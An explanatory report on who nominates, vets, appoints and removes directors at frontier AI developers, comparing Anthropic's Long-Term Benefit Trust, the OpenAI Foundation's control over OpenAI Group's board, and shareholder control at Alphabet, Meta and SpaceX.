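# Who should vet directors of frontier AI developers

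## What does vetting a director involve, and who does it now?

A company's board of directors oversees its management. The board picks the chief executive, monitors their work and can replace them. Most directors of a large company do not work there day to day. They meet several times a year, read what management sends them, ask questions and vote. At the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, directors can vote to approve, delay or stop a new model.

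Vetting a director means checking whether a person is fit for the job, before they join the board or while they serve on it. It is separate from the legal power to put them on the board. Who should vet directors at frontier AI developers is an open question, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX (xAI's owner) currently divide power over board seats in quite different ways.

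### What directors do and what they owe

When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its governance plans in 2023, it first described how American companies are governed by default. The board selects and oversees the leadership, which hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic said these arrangements push directors towards the financial interests of stockholders.

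A board acts as a body, so a single director has one vote and cannot give orders alone. Influence over the company therefore depends on who sits on the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives the example of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and can only elect directors who might do so.

Lawyers usually divide what a director owes the company into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, so a director who approves a huge contract for computing power without reading it may breach that duty. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own, which a director may fail to do by approving the contract while owning part of the supplier. American courts rarely punish directors for honest, informed decisions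 that turn out badly. Because the law deals mostly with carelessness and conflicts of interest, good judgment on a board depends on who is chosen to serve.

Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of building and looking after advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's *Our structure* similarly states that OpenAI Group, the for-profit arm, must advance its mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders.

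In 2023 Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "permits" directors to strike this balance, but its 2026 prospectus says the company is "required" to. Either wording protects a director who gives up profit for safety, but a requirement also exposes one who never considers the trade. Neither specifies how much weight each interest should get. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* cites experts who think the structure leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test when the public benefit becomes costly.

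The PBC form also does not change who chooses directors. It gives the public no vote, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders. It matters who the directors are in large part because two directors under the same legal duty could look at the same worrying test results, vote opposite ways on a release, and both stay within the law.

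### Five acts that people run together

Choosing a director can involve up to five separate decisions. Nominating is putting a name forward. Vetting is checking the candidate. Appointing is the legal act that fills the seat, by a vote or a written decision. Objecting is using a right to block an appointment made by someone else. Removing is ending a director's service before the term is up.

Ruth Halvorsen, an invented candidate for the board of an invented AI developer, is a retired head of safety at an airline. The chief executive mentions her to a committee of sitting directors, which nominates her. A search firm vets her by confirming her employment record and calling former colleagues. It finds that she owns shares in a chip supplier, and she agrees to sell them. A trust with special voting shares appoints her. A regulator has thirty days to object and does not. Two years later the ordinary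 shareholders, angry about a delayed product, remove her.

The trust may have less power than it appears to, because it saw only one name. If the committee never sends it a second, the trust can only accept or reject the committee's choice. The regulator could have blocked Halvorsen but had no power to appoint anyone. The shareholders could end her service, but the trust would then pick her successor. If the search firm had missed the chip shares, every later body would have unknowingly relied on a bad check.

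Real companies also divide the powers to appoint and remove directors. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed OpenAI's restructuring, says the nonprofit board has the sole right to hire directors of the for-profit company but shares the right to fire them.

According to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board committee that handles nominations, while an independent trust elects the majority of directors. Exchange rules normally call for independent directors on the nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder has majority power over director elections.

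A director who loses an election does not always leave the board. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the votes at the meeting, and the board "expects" one who falls short to tender a resignation, but tendering it does not by itself remove the director.

### What "fit" means

Fitness for any board seat has four components. Competence is the knowledge and experience to understand and challenge management's proposals. Integrity is a record of honesty and following the rules. Independence is freedom from financial, employment or personal ties that would bias the person's judgment. The fourth component is available time, since a director who already sits on four boards may not read the papers for a fifth. If a company's own rules require it, commitment to the mission is another component.

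A director's circumstances can change after appointment, so vetting continues during service. Under Alphabet's guidelines, a committee reviews whether a director whose occupation has changed still meets the board's membership criteria and independence requirements.

Competence and independence can also conflict in one candidate. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, recently appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Few would dispute his competence in the subject. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, and he is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Because of this conflict, he is to recuse himself in his government job from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In 2023 he was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust. People who know this field well tend to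 have worked for, advised or overseen the companies in it, so a strict independence requirement would exclude many qualified candidates.

### Who holds the power today

A gatekeeper is a body whose approval, vote or certification a person needs to become or remain a director. There are four main candidates for gatekeeper at a frontier AI developer.

A licensing regulator would be a public authority whose approval every director needs, much like bank supervisors in many countries. A mission trust or nonprofit parent is a private body, outside the investors' control, that has power over board seats so it can protect the company's stated purpose. Shareholders can judge directors by voting on them. The company can also vet its own directors, certify that they are fit and publish enough information for others to judge the claim.

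The trust and the nonprofit parent are both in operation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the board's seven seats before the company's public listing. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred investors had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and left a fourth seat vacant. The listing changed who elects the directors that the trust does not. Anthropic (2026) announced the close of its public offering on 20 November, and under the terms in the prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders now has 50.1% of the vote on each of those directors.

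The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY were joining the boards.

Shareholders elect the directors at the other three companies, though very few people can control the vote. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which tells investors what they will vote on, lists ten directors for election in June by holders of its Class A and Class B shares. Two of the ten, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes.

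Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes at Meta, about 60.6% on 1 October according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) shows what a majority can do. Holding companies with about 56.1% of the vote, a narrower count of much the same block, approved a rewrite of the company's charter by written consent, and the other shareholders received a notice.

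The evidence on SpaceX comes from press reports. Elon Musk has over 80% of the votes and controls changes to the board, according to *SpaceX élargit son conseil d’administration avec l’arrivée de Roelof Botha* (2026), an article from the French technology site Begeek.

The position in November 2026 is therefore as follows.

| Company | Who appoints the directors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority; stockholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of that vote in the co-founders' hands | Anthropic |
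| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group | OpenAI |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Class A and Class B shareholders, at the annual meeting | Alphabet |
| Meta | Shareholders, of whom Mark Zuckerberg has about 60.6% of the vote | CNA |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, of whom Elon Musk has over 80% of the vote | Begeek |

The table shows only who appoints directors. Who proposes the candidates and who checks them is harder to find out.

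### Three tests for a gatekeeper

Political interference is the use of a public power over appointments to reward, punish or steer a company for reasons unrelated to fitness. An official might delay Ruth Halvorsen's file for eight months because her company has sued the government, or approve a much weaker candidate in a week because the candidate's company has been helpful. Any choice of gatekeeper should take into account who could abuse the power. With a regulator, that includes whoever appoints its head and sets its budget. Trustees and investors hold no public power, but a government that buys a company's products or investigates its conduct may still be able to pressure them.

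Insider control is the situation in which founders, executives or sitting directors decide in practice who will oversee them, whatever the charter says. For example, TechCentral's *Prominent South African investor joins the board of SpaceX* (2026) describes how SpaceX added Roelof Botha in June as an independent director and audit committee member, citing his long experience with public companies. Musk had hired Botha at PayPal in 2000, and until late 2025 Botha ran Sequoia Capital, which owns 1.5% of SpaceX. These ties don't show that he is unfit, and he may well meet the exchange's definition of independence. But he has a quarter-century of shared history with Musk, who controls the board's membership, and investors can't tell from the label "independent" how much that history matters.

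The same question applies when a mission guardian has the power to appoint directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation mostly appointed its own directors to the board of OpenAI Group. All but one of the Foundation's directors took seats on that board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman.

The third question is verifiability, or how far someone outside the company can check that the vetting took place and that its result was sound. In Halvorsen's case, a journalist could confirm her career and, if the company is listed, read the vote count. The journalist could not find out whether the search firm called her former colleagues, or what was said. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation published Christiano's career history and the terms of his recusal when he was appointed, but not who proposed him, who else it considered or what checks it ran.

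Official filings reveal less about a director's fitness than a newcomer might expect. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator has approved the shares or ruled on the document's accuracy. The Securities and Exchange Commission makes companies disclose facts about their directors but does not certify that the directors are any good. Some information will stay private under any gatekeeper, because former colleagues speak more freely about a candidate when they know their comments won't be published.

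## How does Anthropic's trust choose directors?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has room for five trustees, all from outside the company. They choose one another and most of Anthropic's directors. Someone must therefore judge who is fit to be a trustee, and the trustees must then judge who is fit to be a director.

### Who picks the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, according to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 account of the plan. Trustees serve one-year terms, and current trustees vote on their successors.

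Anthropic has since said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". It described this rule in June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, became a trustee, and again in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined.

Because the wording provides for consultation rather than consent, the company can argue against a candidate but cannot block one. The wording doesn't specify who speaks for Anthropic, whether management can suggest its own candidates, or whether the trustees also consult the company before renewing a colleague's term. Renewal matters because terms last only one year, so a trustee who had just forced an unwelcome director on the company might need a new term within months.

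Trustees have no direct financial reason to please management. They hold no equity, take no share of the profits, and are paid only for their time, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026. However, they work closely with management and also choose directors who oversee it. The trust advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

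The trust's instructions also cover more than safety. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an arrangement in which trustees must use their powers to make the company combine its pursuit of profit with its mission. A trustee who chose a director mainly for commercial skill could be following those instructions.

### Who the trustees are now

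Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, left long ago. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that the terms of two others, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, ended in January 2026. Cuéllar joined at the same time, but by October he no longer appeared among the trustees.

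The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist and former dean of science at Harvard, who joined on 21 October 2026. He filled one of two vacancies, according to *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, a UA.News summary of a Fortune report. When Anthropic went public a month later, the trust had four trustees (Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs) and one vacancy.

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, raised this in a forum comment when the trust was down to Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. He thought that foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented and the danger of losing control of AI systems less so, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Stubbs, a scientist who has since joined, has written about AI models giving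 researchers different answers to the same question. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

Vetting a director is mostly a matter of judging people, and someone who has run a central bank or a large charity has done a lot of that. But a director of Anthropic may have to decide whether a worrying test result should delay a model's release, and a trustee with no background in such tests will struggle to tell whether a candidate could challenge management on that decision. The trust could hire advisers or ask Anthropic's own researchers, though the researchers work for the people the director would oversee.

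### What the Class T share does

Shareholders elect directors under American company law, so Anthropic made the trust a shareholder. At the close of a funding round in 2023, Anthropic created a new class of stock, Class T, solely for the trust. The trust now holds a single Class T share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The share exists to elect certain directors. It pays nothing and carries no vote on most matters that other shareholders vote on.

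Once the trustees choose a person, they vote the trust's Class T share. Nobody else owns any Class T stock, so their vote fills the seat. They can also use the share to remove a director they have elected, which lets them correct a mistake or replace someone who turns out to have no time for the work.

The trust gained this power in stages. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, with earlier steps tied to dates and to how much money the company had raised. An earlier version of the company's charter set the last step at 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

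TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported in 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in roughly a year, yet the company did not announce a majority of trust-appointed directors until April 2026. The eight months ran from a decision by the board, so directors whom the trust had not chosen had some influence over when it could choose a majority. The trustees may also have taken their time.

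The trust elects a majority of the board's authorised seats, according to NDTV Profit, and these include any vacant ones. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* gives the number as four out of seven, with the founders effectively controlling the other three.

The four Class T seats make up a majority of one on the seven-member board, but thezvi describes one of them as "trickier" than the rest. If the trustees could not fill that seat entirely as they wished, they would have a free choice of only three directors, one short of a majority.

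### The directors the trust has chosen

The trust first appointed a director in May 2024, choosing Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent. Kingston dates Kreps's departure to 22 May 2026, citing his LinkedIn announcement.

The trust chose Reed Hastings for Anthropic's board in May 2025. He co-founded Netflix, ran it for more than 25 years, and has served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah said the trust chose him for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. He is now the lead independent director.

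Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, joined the board on 13 February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most heavily regulated industries. Like AI developers, drug companies have to decide when a product is safe enough to release, and they lose money while they wait.

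Accounts differ over whether the trust appointed Liddell. Anthropic credited the trust when it announced Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but Kingston found that it did not do so for Liddell. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. The board then had seven members, so a majority required at least four, but Anthropic had publicly credited only three to the trust.

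Kingston first took Liddell to be the fourth trust appointee. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president, though his list of the board in the same comment still places her among the directors elected by stockholders. The LessWrong writer loops, describing the board shortly before the listing, assigns Liddell's seat to the trust and Amodei's to the common shareholders. That version accounts for all seven seats and fits Anthropic's statement in April, so it is probably right. Outsiders had to work out by elimination who had appointed one of the company's directors.

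Kreps's departure then left the trust without a majority in practice, since it had elected only three of the six remaining directors. Only the trust can fill its fourth seat, which was still empty when loops described the board. The trust's three directors could block a proposal by voting together, because a tied vote fails, but to pass one they needed the vote of a founder or of Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors chose.

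### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's announcements show what the trust valued in each director but contain much less about how it vetted them. The announcement about Hastings gives his career, his donations, and praise from Shah and Daniela Amodei. It doesn't mention how many other people the trust considered, who first suggested him, whether anyone spoke to his former colleagues, or how the trust looked for conflicts of interest.

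Competence is the easiest component of fitness for an outsider to judge in the trust's choices, since all four directors had held senior jobs in public view. Integrity is harder to judge, because a long public career without scandal is only weak evidence of it.

The directors' independence depends on details that the announcements leave out. Hastings once sat on the board of Microsoft, from which Anthropic has since agreed to buy $31 billion of cloud computing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A vetting report would normally record whether he still owned Microsoft shares, though an old board seat alone is no reason to exclude anyone. The most obvious question about Narasimhan is whether he has enough time, since he runs a global drug company and also serves on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. The trustees may have asked him how he would manage both jobs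 and heard a good answer, but nobody outside can confirm this.

Commitment to the mission is the hardest quality to verify. Hastings said he was joining because he believed in Anthropic's approach to developing AI. Almost anyone accepting the seat would say something similar, so his statement is little evidence of how he would respond to an expensive delay.

### The president on the nominating committee

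Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's nominating committee, although exchange rules normally keep executives off such committees. She is the company's president and a co-founder, and Financial Express reports that she also chairs the board. Her brother Dario is the chief executive.

Reuters explains that the trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, which exempts it from the rule requiring independent nominators. The usual argument for such an exemption is that independent nominators achieve little when one holder decides the elections. The trust is meant to protect Anthropic from pressure to make a profit, but its power over elections has the side effect of allowing an executive to help pick board candidates.

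The trust alone holds the Class T share, so the committee has no formal power to fill a Class T seat or remove the director who holds it. Even if every committee member disliked Narasimhan, he would keep his seat for as long as the trustees wanted him there.

The committee could still influence the trust informally by suggesting names, passing on opinions about a candidate, and describing what skills the board lacks. Trustees are part-time outsiders, and Anthropic's executives know far more people who might make good directors of an AI company. If the trustees came to rely on the committee for names, they would be in the same position as the hypothetical trust that saw only Ruth Halvorsen's file.

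Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has publicly welcomed Hastings and Narasimhan as directors, and Cuéllar and Stubbs as trustees. A company president would do that under almost any selection process, so it is poor evidence that she chose them. But because she welcomed them, their appointments can't show whether the trust would choose someone management opposed.

Insiders have a more direct route to filling the board's other seats, because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on every seat except the trust's. An executive who is a founder can therefore help nominate a candidate and then, with her co-founders, cast the deciding vote.

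Reuters reports that Liddell and Narasimhan are the only members of the safety and risk committee. If Liddell's seat does belong to the trust, the trust chose every member of the committee that looks most closely at whether a model is dangerous, and no founder or investor representative sits on it.

### Why Anthropic built it, and why critics doubted it

Anthropic wanted directors who would answer to someone other than investors at a few critical moments. In 2023 it described "key junctures" at which its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Directors whom stockholders can replace may find it hard to hold back a profitable model at such a moment. A director chosen by people with no stake in the company has less reason to fear being removed for doing so.

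Anthropic also wanted to avoid a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, when directors dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him within five days under pressure from investors and staff. TIME reported that clients and investors asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the mission, whereas OpenAI's had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. The trust chooses directors but does not run the company, and the directors it chooses have the same legal duties as those elected by other shareholders.

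Anthropic called the trust an experiment and planned for the possibility that it would go wrong. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required share of the vote would rise as the trust gained board seats. This provision makes some sense, because five trustees who chose one another would otherwise be very hard to remove if they proved foolish or captured by an outside interest.

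Critics saw the same provision as a weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The criticism is that, without the trust agreement and a list of who held the votes, nobody outside Anthropic could tell how easily shareholders could abolish the trust. Suppose the rule required two-thirds of the vote, and the founders and two large investors together held 70%. Those few holders could abolish the trust on their own. If the rule required 90% and the shares were widely spread, the trust would be almost impossible to abolish. In either case, the company could truthfully claim that a supermajority protected its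 trust.

Later reports put the threshold at 85%, which would be strong protection if the shares were spread among many holders. Even so, Kreps and Hastings joined the board when the public knew about the trust's powers mainly from summaries. The registration statement for the 2026 listing described the share classes in a legal document, and investors can sue if such a document contains false statements. This made the arrangement easier to verify, but it came three years after the trust was set up, and only when Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public.

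### How the company can end the trust

The listing also replaced the rule for dissolving the trust. According to NPR, this now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. thezvi instead writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The two descriptions probably refer to the same rule. Anthropic gives employees other than the founders Class E stock, which gives them no money but lets them vote on a limited set of matters. If ending the trust is one of those matters, employees' votes count towards the shareholder majority that NPR describes. The founders' special 50.1% vote probably does not count towards that majority. It applies to general shareholder matters, and if it applied here, the founders would have a majority without the employees.

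Rough figures suggest that founders and employees might reach a majority with little or no help from public investors. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. If these figures do not overlap, the two groups hold at least $372 billion of a company worth more than $1 trillion, which is well short of half. But Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no general vote and so are left out of the count, and employees get Class E votes on top of those from their ordinary shares.

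Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces and neutralise the trust's control rights in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for more tests. Most of the people voting would have a great deal of money at stake.

Class E complicates that picture a little because, by thezvi's account, employees receive its extra votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A fall in the share price would therefore cost the charities more than it would cost these employees. It is a reasonable guess that they would be more willing to accept a costly delay.

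Compared with the reported 85% rule, the new rule shifts the risk of the trust being ended from investors to founders. Under the old rule, any group with more than 15% of the vote could block an attempt to end the trust, but a broad enough coalition could end it even if some founders objected. Now any one founder can block such an attempt, so investors can't end the trust unless all seven founders agree. If all seven do agree, they need only a simple majority of the other votes, much less than the 85% required before.

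The seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so a unanimous vote is easier to imagine here than at most companies. But all seven would have to put their names to abolishing a safeguard they created and advertised, and the embarrassment of doing that in front of the press and their own staff may be the trust's best protection.

The founders' and staff's power to dissolve the trust could affect its choices even if they never use it, because it gives trustees a reason to avoid directors whom both groups would strongly resent. Trustees might pass over a blunt safety specialist in favour of a respected chief executive. The appointments so far fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if the trustees thought that experienced executives make the best directors.

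Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay its Mythos model for several months in 2026. He adds that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its rivals at the time. Since the trust and the founders agreed, the episode can't show which would prevail in a disagreement.

Once most of the founders have left, their Class F share and the employees' Class E shares expire. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T stock ceases to exist or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. In either case, Reuters reports, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but trustees with no stake in Anthropic would no longer choose them.

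## How does OpenAI's nonprofit parent choose directors?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, whereas Anthropic's trust elects only a majority of Anthropic's board. However, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they help elect, while the Foundation's directors have mostly appointed themselves to OpenAI Group's board.

### The power over OpenAI Group's seats

The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's shares of the same name. Under a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds this stock. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to create other shares that vote in director elections, except for some Class B stock. A new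 investor therefore can't easily bargain for a vote on directors.

Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. Anthropic's founders and other shareholders can end its trust if enough of them agree, but the memorandum provides for no such vote at OpenAI.

The Foundation shares the power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), two-thirds of OpenAI Group's shareholders can also dismiss a director, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every share counts equally, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required about nine-tenths of all the other shares, which was impossible without Microsoft. Later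 funding rounds will have changed these figures somewhat.

If shareholders managed to remove a director, the Foundation could still choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain nevertheless argues that the right to remove directors weakens the Foundation, because shareholders could use it against directors they consider too attached to the mission.

### Who chooses the Foundation's directors

OpenAI explains on its structure page who appoints OpenAI Group's directors, but not who elects the Foundation's. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and if it has no voting members either, its sitting directors usually elect new directors. The Foundation probably works this way, because it announces its own new directors and the California memorandum mentions no outside body with a vote on them.

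If the Foundation's directors elect new directors themselves, they vet one another, much as Anthropic's trustees do. Unlike the trustees, they include the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who would help elect the people who oversee him unless he stays out of those votes.

### November 2023

The present board resulted from a crisis in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

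On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

The four directors had the legal power to fire Altman but could not make the decision last. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and had no seat on its board, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Neither Microsoft nor the employees could vote on directors, but if the staff had gone, the board would have had little to govern.

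Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new initial board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not get his board seat back at first.

The outgoing directors had the formal authority to fill the seats, but the new board was part of the agreement that brought Altman back. Altman, whom they had just dismissed as chief executive, was therefore negotiating over who would oversee him. He didn't get everything he might have wanted, since D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board. But it would have been hard to vet any director properly in five days, with most of the staff threatening to leave.

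In March 2024 the new board gave Altman a seat and added three outsiders, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Only two of the six directors from November 2023, D'Angelo and Altman, still serve.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have turned the nonprofit into an ordinary charity with no control over the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to deal with Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it is based. Under Delaware law Jennings represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity.

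OpenAI changed its plan after talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. In May, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder. In October, Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object to the restructuring. Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half and had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

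The California memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and, in the board's own judgment, have no tie that could compromise them. It also requires OpenAI Group to have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up only of independent directors.

The rule on nominations is stricter than Anthropic's practice, since Anthropic's president sits on its nominating committee. But the rule places the nominating committee inside OpenAI Group, while the Foundation appoints the directors. The Foundation's board might therefore receive candidates from a committee of the company it is supposed to control. The Foundation can look elsewhere for candidates, and the arrangement may make little difference in practice because the committee's members are probably also Foundation directors.

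The memorandum contains fewer conditions for the Foundation's own board. The chair of its Safety and Security Committee may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and within a year at least one other Foundation director also had to be off that board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training, so an employee of the for-profit company helps teach directors about their duties to the nonprofit.

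OpenAI must also keep California Attorney General Rob Bonta informed. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control at OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, or an amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. Moving either headquarters out of California also requires notice. Bonta can hire experts to review most of these plans at the Foundation's expense.

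### What neither official may do

The memorandum doesn't give California's attorney general the power to approve or reject individual directors. The Foundation also doesn't have to notify him before appointing one, because the notice requirement covers changes in the company's structure, not changes in who serves as a director.

Delaware's terms appear to be similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Jennings secured, which do not include a right to approve directors. She is to receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". That phrase might cover replacing most of a board at once, but notice alone would not let her block the change.

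Even for the structural changes, the memorandum gives Bonta no express veto. If he objected, he would probably have to go to court, which he reserved the right to do. Not For Private Gain argues that both officials could in principle step in if the Foundation appointed directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. The officials would have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties, which is much harder than rejecting a weak candidate before appointment.

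Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safety practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the company tested models without proper safeguards even though it knew they were dangerous, and he blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The suit relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. A year earlier, he had helped set the rules for OpenAI's board, but he had no say over who joined it.

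These limits leave little room for political interference in individual appointments, since neither official can hold up a candidate to punish OpenAI for something unrelated. The drawback is that nobody outside OpenAI has to judge a candidate fit before they join the board.

### The same people on both boards

The Foundation now has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, in which critics grade OpenAI's first year under the memorandum, calls this a structural conflict of interest. The Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to a charitable mission, while OpenAI Group is under heavy pressure to earn returns for investors.

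OpenAI says the overlap between its nonprofit and company boards avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the company's structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. There is a reasonable case for some overlap, because a director on both boards sees the company's plans and accounts first-hand, whereas a separate nonprofit board might know only what the company chose to tell it.

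The memorandum also removes part of the conflict. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A director who votes on a dangerous model thus has the same duty on either board. The duties can differ on other matters. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example, where a policy that suits investors might be bad for the public.

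The rule on safety helps less when the Foundation decides who should sit on OpenAI Group's board. Suppose the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board concluded that the company's board had ignored serious warnings and should be removed. They would need six of eleven votes, so at least four other directors would have to vote to remove a board they sit on. Not For Private Gain warns that if directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire will be "effectively meaningless".

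Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as people who largely defer to Altman. The article cites no votes or incidents to support this judgment, but an outsider would have trouble refuting it because the two boards don't publish how their members vote.

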